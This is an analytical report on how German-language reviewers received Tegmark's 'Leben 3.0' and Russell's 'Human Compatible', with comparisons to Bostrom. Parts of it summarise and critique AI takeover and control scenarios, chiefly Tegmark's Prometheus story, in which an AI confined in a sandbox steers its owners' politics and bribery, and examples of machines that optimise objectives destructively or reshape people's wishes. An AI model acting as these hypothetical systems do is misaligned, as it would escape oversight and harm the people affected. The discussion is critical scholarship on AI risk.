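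The American magazine Nautilus was similarly careful when it printed the story separately in English as *The Last Invention of Man*. The line under the title is about how AI "might" take over the world.

Tegmark's way of telling the story has the opposite effect. He writes in the past tense, names real companies and shows his calculations. Each dollar the team spends on Amazon's rented computers earns more than two on Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and customers pay after about eight hours. The money therefore doubles every eight hours, which Tegmark converts into a return of 9 per cent an hour, or eightfold growth in a day. He does the same for computer games, which the team decides against. An outlay of one million dollars would bring in 250 million in a week, roughly eight doublings in eight days, or 3 per cent an hour.

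The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a return that Tegmark made up. He also gives the team a reason for every choice. The team avoids the stock market because new rules on derivatives have reduced the opportunities and because it expects to earn far more by selling its own products. It begins with animated films because simulated actors who looked human would raise awkward questions about who they were. Such details make a story easier to believe, but they make it less likely to come true as a forecast, since they would all have to happen together.

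The German text contains a chronological error. Prometheus is still bad at making films on Sunday morning, yet the team watches its first film on Saturday evening. The argument doesn't depend on this, but an unsympathetic reviewer could have cited it.

On balance, the objection is justified against Tegmark's publisher but not against Tegmark, who presents the story as something that could happen and separates it from the rest of the book. German readers who had first read the blurb about what awaits humanity had good reason to expect a prediction.

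### Could one team get so far ahead?

The Prometheus story in "Leben 3.0" is offered only as a possibility, but it still has to be possible, and the objection here is to a step in the argument. When the team switches Prometheus on, it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems, but much faster. In the time a person needs to drink a can of Red Bull, it puts the equivalent of several thousand years of one person's work into a problem. By ten in the morning it has designed version 2.0, which is better but still below human level. Version 5.0, at two in the afternoon, leaves the team in awe.

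Tegmark's software explosion depends on whether a huge quantity of slightly inferior work adds up to a better design. It may, if the work is mainly thinking. But if each new design also has to be trained and tested, Prometheus must wait for its own computers, which don't get faster when the programmer does. Tegmark sees this difficulty when he comes to physical inventions. He explains that human research takes years because of slow rounds of trial and error, and he has Prometheus plan the rounds in advance, so that the remaining limit is how quickly the hired engineers can understand and build things. Even so, it takes up to two years to produce better computers than the world has seen. The software explosion is over in a day because Tegmark includes no comparable delay.

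Those computers are also relevant to a complaint in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. Hanson objects that Tegmark's book is supposed to be about life that redesigns its own hardware but contains little on the subject. The introduction does include an example, in which Prometheus designs new data centres using ordinary parts and the team later secretly upgrades Prometheus with machines built from its own research. But Hanson is right about how little there is, since the passage is brief and concerns faster computers rather than a new kind of body.

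The team's motives are a second difficulty. Tegmark compares its members to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who built the atomic bomb because they feared that somebody with worse intentions would build it first. The comparison implies a close race, but no rival machine appears in the two years during which the team's companies spread through the world economy. If others were near enough to justify the hurry, some of them should have built one by then, or at least have recognised that a machine like Prometheus was behind the companies. Tegmark's answer is extensive secrecy. The team hides behind shell companies, hires real scriptwriters who know nothing about Prometheus, and places imaginary film studios in Yakutsk and Tiruchirappalli, where few journalists will go to check.

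Readers who worry more about AI than Tegmark's opening invites them to could make the opposite objection, that the team keeps its machine locked up too easily. For the small paid tasks, Prometheus writes software that the team runs inside a simulated computer nicknamed Pandora's box. The program receives a single sound recording and produces a single transcript, and the team then wipes the memory so that the program cannot learn from one job to the next. Tegmark writes that the software can no more leave the box than people, however clever, can travel faster than light.

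Prometheus has a wider channel, because it sends documents to the Omegas, who treat it as an oracle. It recommends which politicians to flatter, which to expose, and whom to bribe and how. A machine whose advice people follow already has power outside its server room. The story works because Prometheus happens to serve its owners, and the Omegas admit that they do not know what goals it may develop as it improves itself.

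Tegmark deals with both difficulties in his fourth chapter, which has 17 pages on how Prometheus takes over the world, then seven on slow beginnings and on scenarios in which several powers share control. The book therefore includes the alternative that Hanson finds more plausible, but it gets less than half the space and comes long after most readers have formed a picture of the danger.

### Do the far-future chapters weaken the near-term ones?

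A reader who accepts all this may still think other dangers deserve attention first. *Leben 3.0* discusses near-term dangers but gives more space to the distant future. The near-term chapter is about 75 pages long, with 12 pages on weapons, 17 on jobs and wages, and the rest on topics such as recent breakthroughs, faulty software and the law. The two chapters on the next ten thousand years and the next billions of years total 130 pages.

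The near-term chapter doesn't depend on the later ones. A reader who finds the settlement of other galaxies absurd can still want rules for autonomous weapons, and Tegmark makes this easier to see by putting the near future first. If the far-future chapters do any harm, they mislead readers about what Tegmark thinks is important.

Impett describes *Life 3.0* as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worth the bet even if his existence is doubtful, because the possible reward is infinite. The comparison fits the chapter on "Unsere kosmische Mitgift" ("Our cosmic endowment") quite well, because once billions of years are at stake, even a very small chance of losing them can seem to outweigh every ordinary problem, including the ones in chapter 3.

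It fits the rest of the book badly. Tegmark reports that many AI researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive during the coming century, so he does not present the chance as tiny. His argument for early safety work, which uses the example of the fire extinguisher, requires only that an accident could be too large to learn from afterwards, and doesn't depend on claims about galaxies. He could have left out the cosmic chapter and kept the warning, and critics who object to the priority he gives the risk would have had to answer a stronger version of his argument.

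The introduction actually deals with jobs as part of its far-fetched plot. Robots from the team's companies gradually replace most workers in factories, transport, warehouses, shops, building, mining, farming, forestry and fishing. The companies then spend part of their profits on hiring people for community projects, often people whose former employers they have put out of business. The new jobs in richer regions are in nursing, culture and city planning, and in poorer regions people also build schools and homes. In Tegmark's story, nearly everyone agrees that this work was long overdue.

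This is a clever picture of dependence, because people keep their incomes but lose any say over where the money comes from. It also solves mass unemployment very easily, using a secret monopoly's almost unlimited profits. A reviewer interested in work rather than superintelligence would have had good reason to question Tegmark about this and to turn to his separate section on jobs and wages.

### Does the definition of intelligence settle the question in advance?

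Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". A reader could easily suspect that he chose a definition machines can meet and then announced that machines can be intelligent. This would be an objection to the book's premise.

The suspicion is partly justified. Under this definition a chess program has some intelligence, because winning at chess is a complex goal. The definition therefore rules out, without argument, the view that intelligence requires understanding or experience. But it does not establish that a machine will ever outdo people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or that this could happen soon, because those are claims about what engineers can build.

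Tegmark assumes that a machine can have goals. One might reply that a chess program wants nothing, and that the goal belongs to the programmer. Tegmark devotes a chapter to this, moving from the origin of goals in physics to their evolution in living things, their pursuit in human psychology, and finally machines, under the heading "Ausgliederung von Zielen" ("Outsourcing goals"). With that heading he concedes part of the objection, since the goals people outsource were theirs first. He discusses experience in a separate chapter of about fifty pages, where he asks whether consciousness is a scientific question at all, so he is not claiming that reaching goals is all there is to a mind.

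The more important assumption is that any goal counts. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever they are, then a machine can be brilliant and still pursue something worthless. Bostrom needs the orthogonality thesis to reach this conclusion, while Tegmark gets much of it from his definition. Someone who thinks an intelligent being must also be able to judge its goals will feel cheated. The German philosopher Max Horkheimer made a related complaint in the 1940s, that modern thought had reduced reason to the choice of means.

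The complaint is a serious objection to Tegmark's use of the word "intelligence", but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. A critic may reserve the word for beings that choose their goals wisely and call what Tegmark describes "competence". People would then still have to worry about extremely competent machines, because nobody has shown that such machines would also become wise.

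## What did German-language reviewers say about "Human Compatible"?

German-language reviewers praised *Human Compatible*, and nearly all their known doubts concern Russell's proposed solution rather than his warning. This summary is based on one complete review, which Kolossa published in 2022, and short quotations from twelve others. Searches by title, ISBN and the wording of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), and on Perlentaucher, a German website that summarises newspaper reviews, found none of the twelve in full, so they may contain other objections.

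The English original went on sale on 8 October 2019, according to *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI. The earliest German-language notice found dates from summer 2020, after mitp had published the translation.

### Twelve short notices

A bookseller's page for *Human Compatible* quotes all twelve reviews. Most of the outlets are German, but *Pro Zukunft*, the review magazine of a futures studies library in Salzburg, is Austrian. Another outlet, openTA, is a portal for technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society. None of the outlets is a Swiss newspaper.

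| Outlet | Date | Main point of the quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| *SPS Magazin* (industrial control) | Issue 7/2020 | For general readers and AI specialists |
| FAZ (national daily) | 4 August 2020 | The proposals are the book's real value |
| ekz (library service) | August 2020 | Well structured, with useful notes and appendices |
| CAFM-News (building software) | August 2020 | Clear analysis, with the remedy as a bonus |
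| Materna blog (IT company) | August 2020 | Knowledgeable and optimistic, with many examples |
| ind-ai.net (website) | August 2020 | Realistic and critical |
| openTA (technology assessment) | October 2020 | Enough material for a critical reading |
| iqhaus.de (website) | November 2020 | Looks at all sides without too fixed an opinion |
| *Website Boosting* (online marketing) | Issue 11–12/2020 | An impressive, readable collection of the critical questions |
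| *Pro Zukunft* (futures studies) | Issue 2/2021 | A history of AI, an analysis and a proposal for making it safe |
| *GQ* (men's magazine) | September 2021 | Superintelligence is a serious risk |
| Spiegel Online (news) | July 2023 | Basic explanations and cheerfully ironic thought experiments |

None of these passages contains an objection, as one would expect of quotations chosen to sell a book. Five of them also draw heavily on the blurb from the publisher, mitp, or on Russell's foreword. *GQ*, iqhaus.de and ind-ai.net all credit Russell with "Perspektiven" and "Lösungswege" (ways to a solution), two words from the blurb's last sentence. The ekz reviewer says that Russell explains how natural and artificial intelligence differ and how people can keep machines from becoming uncontrollable, which is the blurb's summary with a few words changed. The line in *SPS Magazin* about who should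 read the book is a shortened version of Russell's foreword.

*GQ* also attributes to Russell the view that people cannot control superintelligent machines. That is closer to Judea Pearl's endorsement, which mitp printed with the blurb, than to Russell's own view, which blames the way engineers design the machines. Such notices show that mitp's publicity reached print, but they are little evidence of whether anyone found the argument convincing. The ekz reviewer, a librarian, did make one independent judgement, approving of the endnotes and appendices.

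The more revealing FAZ passage opens with what looks like a headline, "Ohne Sicherheitsnetz sind wir erledigt" ("Without a safety net we are done for"). The reviewer credits Russell with principles for a tamed AI and calls his proposals the book's real value, perhaps hinting that the other chapters offered less. In the last quoted sentence, the reviewer writes that it is high time to fight for our place in evolution. Russell would hardly put it that way, since he wants to build machines that people would never have to fight, but the reviewer seems to have taken the danger seriously.

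The CAFM-News reviewer, by contrast, valued the analysis more than the solution. The reviewer thought the clear analysis alone made the book worth reading and called the way out "fast schon das Sahnehäubchen" (almost the cream on top). The reviewer also hoped that Russell's approach would make the debate about uncontrollable AI constructive instead of merely calming it down. Both reviewers liked having a remedy to discuss.

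Other remarks concern tone. *Website Boosting* called Russell's prose typically American, although he says in his first chapter that he comes from Birmingham in England. The Materna blogger wrote that he leads readers into a world "we" tend to associate with science fiction, but did so while recommending the book. The compliment on iqhaus.de about avoiding fixed opinions is odd, because Russell argues that his whole field has defined its goal wrongly. The writer on openTA says only that the book "promises" material for a critical reading, which sounds as if the writer had not yet read it.

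The Spiegel quotation comes from Stöcker (2023), *Lesetipps zu künstlicher Intelligenz*, a column recommending "five and a half" books on the essentials of AI. Stöcker teaches in the department of information and media communication at a university of applied sciences in Hamburg. The column appeared in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, when many more people wanted such a list than in 2020. In the quoted line he praises the book's explanations and humour but does not mention Russell's proposed remedy.

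### Why does Kolossa accept the danger?

Kolossa reviewed the book in issue 2/2022 of *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the journal of a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility. Her review appeared almost two years after the German edition, so it falls after the period this report covers. She is professor of cognitive signal processing at the Ruhr University in Bochum, where her group works on machine learning from speech and other time-series data and tries to build language technology that protects privacy.

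In her first sentence, she counts herself among the many people who see current developments in AI as an existential risk. But she does not oppose the technology, and asks who really wants to work with Excel or drive a lorry on the motorway for hours. She thinks AI could also help contain other existential risks by speeding up work in medicine, environmental technology and physics.

Kolossa's worry comes from her own field. A learning system always optimises a cost function, a formula that measures how badly it is doing. A route planner, for example, might simply minimise *F* = travel time. Kolossa thinks it is very hard to write a formula that a superintelligence could optimise without destroying humanity or at least doing severe damage. She retells the story of King Midas and adds a worse case, a machine told to minimise human suffering. Its formula is at its lowest when suffering is exactly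 zero and stays there. A world without people would meet that condition, though she leaves readers to work that out.

She then asks readers to think of a formal cost function that a machine could optimise to the very end, with all its power, without creating an existential problem. The exercise works well as teaching but is weaker as proof, because a reader's failure to find such a function doesn't show that none exists. Much also depends on the words "with all its power", since a route planner with a bad cost function merely produces a bad route.

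Kolossa partly anticipates this reply. She grants that the problem has been comparatively harmless so far, because even the most intelligent systems are still severely limited. But she says many of these limits are changing fast, including those that were supposed to prevent the arming of AI systems. She adds that a person in the loop may not help, because in war, and often on the stock exchange, the operator uses the machine without questioning it. That point suits a journal about peace and computing, and readers can accept it without believing in superintelligence.

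### How does she explain the remedy?

Kolossa presents Russell's three principles as the solution to the exercise. If no explicit formula is safe, the machine should work from an uncertain model of what people want. She emphasises that it must also recognise what it does not know about those wishes and try to learn it, since it cannot serve wishes it does not understand. This learning will never be complete, because preferences differ between people and situations and change over time. In the extreme case, she writes, the machine might switch itself off, if that carried the least risk of acting against people's preferences. In Russell's hotel example, by contrast, the owner switches it off.

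She concludes that machines built on the three principles remain controllable even with outstanding intelligence and the greatest possible access to resources. Russell's calculation does not support such a broad claim, because it covers only one robot, one owner and one decision.

In her next section, she takes much of this back. She writes that the concept raises at least as many questions as it answers, and lists several that may occupy researchers for decades. These questions all arise because Russell's machine still maximises something, namely its expected agreement with human preferences. Engineers no longer have to write down the objective, but they must build the model the machine uses to work out what people want, and a mistake in that model could do as much harm as a badly chosen objective.

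### Can a machine learn what people want from what they do?

Kolossa asks how researchers are to model human preferences, which is difficult because people often act against their own wishes through haste, habit or error. Russell discusses this problem in the ninth chapter of *Human Compatible*, "Komplikationen: Wir" ("Complications: us"). One of his examples is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee made moves that led to his defeat, and a machine that assumed people always act in line with their wishes would infer that he wanted to lose. Russell argues that the machine must allow for the limits of the human mind and interpret the moves as those of a player who wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead.

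This is surely right, but it makes the task larger. A losing move could come from a player who wants to win but miscalculates, or from one who wants to lose and calculates perfectly. The machine cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone, so it needs some theory of how people make mistakes before it can learn anything about what they want.

Kolossa's sharpest question is how to ensure that the model estimates its own uncertainty correctly, or at least does not underestimate it. As the hotel example showed, a machine that is wrongly sure has no reason to defer. This is a practical worry because, under the rules of probability, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose engineers allow for three explanations of a patient's refusal of treatment, but the true one is a fourth. The machine will divide all the probability among those three, and may become more and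 more confident in whichever wrong explanation fits best. Giving every possibility a small initial probability would prevent this, but somebody has to think of the possibilities first, a problem Russell admits.

### Whose wishes count?

Kolossa also asks how the competing aims of many people can lead to one best action. Russell raises this question in his opening chapter, where he notes that the objectives are those of all eight billion of us. His machine predicts what each person wants without having to share those wants or adopt a single set of values.

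Prediction does not settle conflicts between people, however, as Russell shows with two short scenes. In the first, a robot loyal only to its owner delays the UN secretary-general's plane because she has double-booked her evening. Such a robot would be a menace to everyone else. In the second, a robot cares equally about everyone, and nobody would buy it because it tells its tired owner to make her own dinner when people in Somalia need its help more.

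Russell takes his general rule from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that anyone acting for a group should add up its members' preferences. The sum gives strange results when people wish each other ill. Suppose a machine could make one man's life better by 10 points, but three neighbours would each feel 5 points worse out of resentment. The total is 10 − 15 = −5, so the machine doesn't help him. If it ignores the resentment, the total is +10 and it does. Harsanyi suggested leaving ill will out of the sum, and Russell takes up the suggestion.

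Most people would probably agree with them, but it is a moral judgement that the designers make in advance. The machine could not have learned it from the neighbours' behaviour, where it is supposed to look under the third principle. So Russell's answer to Kolossa is reasonable, but it requires engineers to write down a little of what he had hoped they would never need to.

### What if wishes change?

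Kolossa also calls people's aims "often changeable". A machine that goes on learning can keep up with such changes. The greater danger is that it changes what people want, because it can score well most easily when their wishes are easy to satisfy. Russell's example of social media is already a case of this.

Russell replies that machines should learn people's metapreferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences may change. Someone may welcome a change that comes from travel or argument but reject the same change if it comes from manipulation. He warns against reading such wishes too simply. A woman who says she would like to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake in it, and she needs help acting on that preference. The weak point is that people whose minds a machine has changed may well approve of the change afterwards. The machine would therefore have to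 ask them beforehand, about influences they cannot yet imagine.

Russell was still offering his approach as a proposal in 2022, the year of Kolossa's review. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) predicted that the standard model would become steadily less tenable in practice and restated the same remedy. More than six years after the book, he claimed only first answers and a theoretical framework in an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026).

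Kolossa sees the gaps as a reason to start work. She calls Russell's concept the only one capable of aligning machine intelligence with human aims, and gives the book her strongest recommendation. The word "only" is hard to defend, because she compares the concept just with explicit cost functions. One could also restrict what machines can do, or decide not to build the most powerful ones.

She ends by asking researchers to adopt Russell's strategy as mathematicians once adopted David Hilbert's programme to put mathematics on secure foundations. The comparison is risky, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert's programme could not succeed as planned, although the attempt produced much of modern logic. Kolossa acknowledges that the aim may again be too high or unrealistic. Her slogan for the new programme, that responsible AI must support human goals and values, is easier to defend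 than Russell's theory, because it leaves out the uncertainty that distinguishes his approach from general good intentions.

### Did reviewers rely on Russell's standing?

mitp told buyers that nobody could judge the opportunities and risks of AI better than Russell. Reviewers were less emphatic. The writer on openTA called him renowned, and the Materna blogger mentioned his long experience in AI research. None of the twelve quoted passages refers to his textbook, though the full texts may well do so.

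Kolossa mentions it as the standard work on classical AI, but only in a note about Russell after her argument ends. She argues from cost functions, which she could check against her own work. Russell's reputation probably did more to get specialists to read the book than to persuade them.

Russell himself makes more use of the textbook. In the Handelsblatt interview, he recalls that when its first edition came out, he thought dangerous systems were very far off and expected researchers to find reliable safeguards once the risks became visible. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. His authority in this story comes partly from admitting that he, an expert, had been too relaxed, which an outsider could not do.

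### Did the general press pass the book over?

The FAZ is the only daily newspaper known to have reviewed *Human Compatible* in German. A general search can miss reviews, so there may be others in the archives of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Die Zeit*, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, *Der Standard*, the German radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk and the computing magazine *c't*.

The pandemic does little to explain why German-language reviewers paid the book so little attention. Most German bookshops had reopened by the time mitp published it in June 2020, and newspapers still had room for AI. Precht (2020), *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens*, a 256-page essay by a German philosopher, came out on 15 June and was still being discussed in December, when the German magazine *Cicero* published a long attack on it. That article, Kirschfeld (2020), *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*,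 called Precht a "pop star" among German philosophers who was too busy to do his research. Arts editors who wanted only one book about AI that summer may have chosen Precht's because he was a household name, while Russell was a Californian professor on a computer publisher's list. No editor is known to have explained such a choice, so this is a guess from the dates.

mitp's place in the book trade explains the coverage of *Human Compatible* better than the book's English title does, because most of the surviving notices come from the kinds of outlet that a computer publisher supplies. The title may have put off some general readers, but it did not trouble the FAZ's reviewer, who turned it into a German adjective, "humankompatibel". However, Ullstein, which published *Leben 3.0*, is a large general publisher, and no full German review of that book has turned up. Part of the difference in coverage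 between the two books may exist only because a bookseller habitually copies press quotations onto its website.

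## How widely were the books bought and discussed outside the review pages?

There is too little evidence to say how many German-language readers bought *Leben 3.0* or *Human Compatible*, or how often broadcasters and other writers discussed them. There is no known German sales figure, Spiegel bestseller position or place on the shortlist for "Wissensbuch des Jahres", a German prize for popular science, for either book, and no known German-language interview with Tegmark or Russell from 2017 to 2020. The best evidence of demand is that Ullstein reprinted the paperback of *Leben 3.0* in the year it came out, according to a copyright page.

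### What a second printing shows

Tegmark's paperback had a second printing in 2019. Publishers usually reprint when stock is running low and they expect more orders, so this suggests that people were still buying the book more than a year after the hardcover came out, when the launch publicity had ended.

The reprint does not show how many copies Ullstein sold, because the copyright page omits the size of each print run. If Ullstein printed 4,000 copies and reprinted when 500 were left, it had shipped 3,500. If it printed 15,000 and reprinted when 2,000 were left, it had shipped 13,000. Those copies had gone only to shops and wholesalers, and German booksellers can often return unsold books. There were at least two printings, but there may have been more, since a copy from the second cannot list a third. Hardcover sales are also additional to these figures.

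Ullstein reprinted *Leben 3.0* at least once in less than twelve months, and Suhrkamp's 2016 special edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* was in its fourth printing by 2020. Both books kept selling, but the number of printings doesn't show which sold more, because print runs can differ in size. If Suhrkamp printed 2,000 copies at a time and Ullstein 6,000, Suhrkamp's four printings would come to 8,000 copies and Ullstein's two to 12,000. With equal print runs, Suhrkamp would be ahead.

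No reprint of *Human Compatible* is known. Kolossa's review in FIfF-Kommunikation (2022) still listed the 2020 edition at 15 euros. German law requires shops to charge the publisher's set price, but the publisher may lift that requirement after 18 months, for example to clear unwanted stock. The unchanged price is weak evidence that mitp had not done so, though the journal may have copied it from the original edition.

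Counting printings of the German editions also leaves out people who read the books in English. In 2019 Anne Lauscher, who worked in an information systems group at the University of Mannheim, reviewed Tegmark's book in English for the academic journal *Internet Histories*. She reviewed the American paperback, which cost 17 dollars, while Ullstein's hardcover cost 26 euros. The undercount is probably larger for Russell's book, because German readers had to wait eight months for a translation.

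Library copies distort the figures in the opposite direction, because one sale can serve dozens of readers. The favourable review from ekz, which advises public libraries on what to buy, probably helped *Human Compatible* more than a similar one on a company blog, but there is no count of the libraries that followed the advice.

### What a Spiegel list position would show

The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* publishes the country's best-known bestseller lists, which the trade magazine buchreport compiled from 2017 to 2020. Buchreport's publisher, Harenberg, later closed, and another trade magazine took over the lists. The main lists are still compiled weekly, according to BuchMarkt's *FAQ SPIEGEL Bestseller* (2024).

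The sales data come from the market research firm media control, which updates its database daily, according to Feiyr's guide for authors, *Which Author Doesn’t Dream of a Spiegel Bestseller?* The compilers sort titles by subject and format, with separate lists for the *Taschenbuch*, a small, cheap paperback, and the larger *Paperback*. A rank therefore compares a book only with others in the same subject and format. *Leben 3.0* would have competed with hardcover non-fiction in 2017 and with pocket paperbacks in 2019, so its ranks from those two years would not be comparable.

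Russell's book is harder to place. At 15 euros it cost more than a typical *Taschenbuch*, although FIfF-Kommunikation called it one. The compilers would also have had to class it as general non-fiction, a less obvious choice for a book from a publisher of computer manuals than for one from Ullstein.

The trade magazine also followed books that had not reached the lists printed in *Der Spiegel*, so a book missing from those lists can still have a rank. In June 2022, buchreport.express' column *Angeklopft* ("knocking at the door") (2022) reported that a book about the German band Die Ärzte had jumped from 229th to 36th place among the larger paperbacks. Ullstein's collection of speeches by the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had reached 75th among the pocket paperbacks.

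The column's example also shows that rank is a poor guide to the number of copies sold. If sales are inversely proportional to rank, so that the book in 36th place sells one thirty-sixth as many copies as the book in first place, the jump from 229th to 36th multiplies weekly sales by 229 ÷ 36, or about 6.4.

- If the top title sold 5,000 copies that week, the book about the band rose from about 22 copies to 139.
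- If the top title sold 20,000, it rose from about 87 copies to 556.

The two ranks are consistent with either case. If sales fall more gently down the list, in inverse proportion to the square root of the rank, the jump in rank means sales rose by a factor of only 2.5. Converting a rank into copies sold requires at least one actual sales figure from the same list and week.

Weekly lists also favour books that sell quickly. A title that sells 1,000 copies a week for three weeks and then stops may well appear on a list, while one that sells 60 a week for two years may never appear, even though it sells 6,240 copies in total and the first sells only 3,000. Slow, steady sales would fit a book that people discover through university courses, recommendations or later news about AI. Ullstein published the hardcover of "Leben 3.0" in the last months of 2017, when Christmas shopping raises book sales,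 so a given rank would have required more copies than in February.

For now there is no basis for saying whether *Leben 3.0* was a German bestseller. Whether it reached the bestseller lists in its first weeks can be checked, because the trade weekly *buchreport* reported them at the time. The Herzog August Bibliothek, a research library in Wolfenbüttel, Germany, has a record in its online repository for one likely issue, number 48 of 2017, from about the end of November.

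### Interviews and broadcasts

It cannot be confirmed that Tegmark or Russell appeared on talk shows, radio programmes or television features, or gave public lectures, in Germany, Austria or Switzerland from 2017 to 2020. They may still have done so, since a television interview from 2017 could easily be missing from search results. For much of that period, German law required public broadcasters to remove many programmes from their websites after a fixed time, and until 2024 the Austrian broadcaster ORF could keep most of its programmes online for only seven days.

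Russell discussed *Human Compatible* with getAbstract, a company in Lucerne, Switzerland, that sells short summaries of books, largely to businesses. getAbstract published the interview in English as *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. The date is uncertain, so the interview may fall outside the period. Asked why the future of AI should concern everyone and not only software scientists and robot engineers, Russell began with search engines, social media and online shops, which people already used. He said self-driving cars and intelligent assistants would affect everyone as they matured, and that this was just the beginning. He argued that because our whole civilisation is the product of our intelligence, access to much greater intelligence would change it fundamentally, though nobody knows exactly when.

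This opening is much milder than the one in his book, where success in AI might be the last event in human history. A "step-change" could be good or bad. Managers reading the interview would first have read about a technology that was about to transform business, and only later, if at all, about one that might escape control. That makes sense for the audience, but the interviewer had invited Russell to explain why his subject mattered, without raising an objection, so his reply is poor evidence of how much resistance he met.

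A talk show appearance would be better evidence of public discussion than a recorded interview or a documentary clip, because German talk shows usually bring together several guests with opposing views. Another guest might have told Russell that superintelligence was a distraction from surveillance or unemployment, and viewers would have seen his reply. An author has more control in a recorded interview, and a documentary clip mainly shows what the editor found useful.

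The German-language interview that does exist came much later, in February 2026, when Russell told Handelsblatt that he had been working on AI for about 50 years. He recalled realising during his sabbatical in Paris that researchers had no real roadmap to artificial general intelligence, which he described as systems at least equal to people in every dimension. He had therefore begun to worry about such systems before anyone knew how to build them. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, which gave a business newspaper good reason to interview him, so the interview is not evidence of similar interest in the summer of 2020.

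### Other books and official documents

The two books might be expected to come up in works by German authors who were explaining AI to the same public, and in the report of the inquiry commission on AI that the Bundestag, the German parliament, ran from 2018 to 2020. No mention of either book has been confirmed in any of these. Some were published too early to discuss the books, especially Russell's.

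Ranga Yogeshwar's *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* (2017), Manuela Lenzen's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) and *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, all came out before Russell published *Human Compatible* in any language. Yogeshwar would hardly have had time to respond to Tegmark either, since *Life 3.0* appeared in English only at the end of August 2017. Richard David Precht could have used Russell's English edition, but his essay went on sale in the same month as the German one. The commission delivered its final report in autumn 2020, a few months after mitp's German edition. So even if a full search of these works found no mention of Russell, timing would mostly explain it. The absence of Tegmark from a work published in late 2018 or after would be better evidence of how his book was received.

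Similar wording is not reliable evidence that one author had read another, because German publishers used the same phrases to sell different books about AI. According to the publisher's description of his essay, Precht asks what AI does to people's image of themselves and what limits they must set to make the future truly humane. The description also refers to "Menschsein" (being human) in an ever more technological world, which is very close to the subtitle of *Leben 3.0*. Lenzen's subtitle includes the phrase "was uns erwartet" ("what awaits us"), and Ullstein's blurb for Tegmark used "was die Menschheit erwartet" ("what awaits humanity").

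Readers curious about AI could also buy Lenzen's book. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *KI Kollektion 2018* (2018), a selection of books about AI, lists it at 272 pages and 16.95 euros, about half the length of Tegmark's hardcover and 9 euros cheaper. Lenzen, a journalist, explains how algorithms work and what robots have to do with intelligence, asks whether machines can write poetry, compose or paint, and discusses the effects on science, work, the military and personal relationships. The book fair describes her as critical of AI but not opposed to it. Several of these subjects also appear in *Leben 3.0*, so readers who wanted a guide to the technology did not need Tegmark's book. He also offered the story of Prometheus, the twelve futures and the billions of years to come, which were the parts of his book that a sceptical reader would find hardest to accept.

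## Did the physicist and the computer scientist meet less resistance than the philosopher?

The known reviews do not show that Tegmark and Russell met less resistance from German-language reviewers than Bostrom did. Searches found no German-language review of *Superintelligenz* from 2014 or 2015, so there is no baseline for the two later books. The nearest substitutes are a short notice from 2020 and two reviews by philosophers in Germany, one written in English and the other about a different book by Bostrom. These and reviews from Britain and the United States suggest that critics reacted more to particular claims than to the writer's profession.

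### How did reviewers in Germany treat Bostrom?

In a short review in *Physik Journal*, Ulrich Eberl wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* had "erst so richtig befeuert" (really stoked) people's fears of superintelligent machines. He also wrote that Bostrom had thought his experiment through consistently, and he called the book an important warning to everyone who works on AI. He repeated the idea of a very fast intelligence explosion, the most disputed step in the argument, without comment. His only criticism was that the book is not entirely easy to read.

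So a philosopher's warning reached an audience of physicists without any of the four kinds of objection. But Eberl was probably easier to win over than most critics. He lectures and writes about AI, and had published a crime novel set in 2050 in which all the evidence points to a robot as the murderer.

Thorn, a philosopher at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, reviewed the English edition in English. He concluded that Bostrom had successfully defended his main thesis, that there are credible reasons to regard AI as a significant risk to humanity's future. He and a colleague were about to teach a course from the book.

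Thorn's objection, which he called a quibble, was that Bostrom had left out the question of what a machine should accept as evidence. Bostrom assumes that a machine starts with certain probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, machines with moderately different starting probabilities will end up agreeing. Bostrom concluded from this that giving a machine sound standards of belief may be easier than giving it the right goals.

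For example, suppose two machines put the chance that a valve is closed at 30 and 60 per cent, and a sensor that is right nine times out of ten shows "closed". If the machines update only on the sensor's reading, their estimates rise to about 79 and 93 per cent. If they treat it as certain that the valve *is* closed, both estimates rise to 100 per cent. The machines then agree, but if the sensor was wrong, they are both wrong too, and updating by the rules of probability can never lower their estimates again.

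Thorn's objection implies a greater danger, because it adds a problem that engineers would have to solve. In a simple count of objections it would appear as resistance to Bostrom, although Thorn was more worried on this point than Bostrom himself. Thorn also defended giving the risk priority, arguing that the stakes are so high that people ought to take the warnings seriously, even though nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Impett mocked similar reasoning in Tegmark's book as a version of Pascal's wager.

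Rosengrün (2020), a philosopher of technology at CODE in Berlin, was much angrier in his review of *Die Zukunft der Menschheit* ("The future of humanity"), six older essays by Bostrom that Suhrkamp published in 2018, again in Jan-Erik Strasser's translation. Only some of the essays touch on AI, and he warned admirers of *Superintelligenz* that they would probably be disappointed.

Rosengrün objected above all to Bostrom's ethics, which he called a naive utilitarianism that tries to turn every moral question into a quantity. In one passage, Bostrom writes that the life of someone who dies at 15 of an agonising disease, after extreme poverty and isolation, is usually worth less than a life of 80 happy and creative years. Rosengrün called this kind of reckoning a perversion. He acknowledged that Bostrom gives both people the same moral status, but thought this no longer helped.

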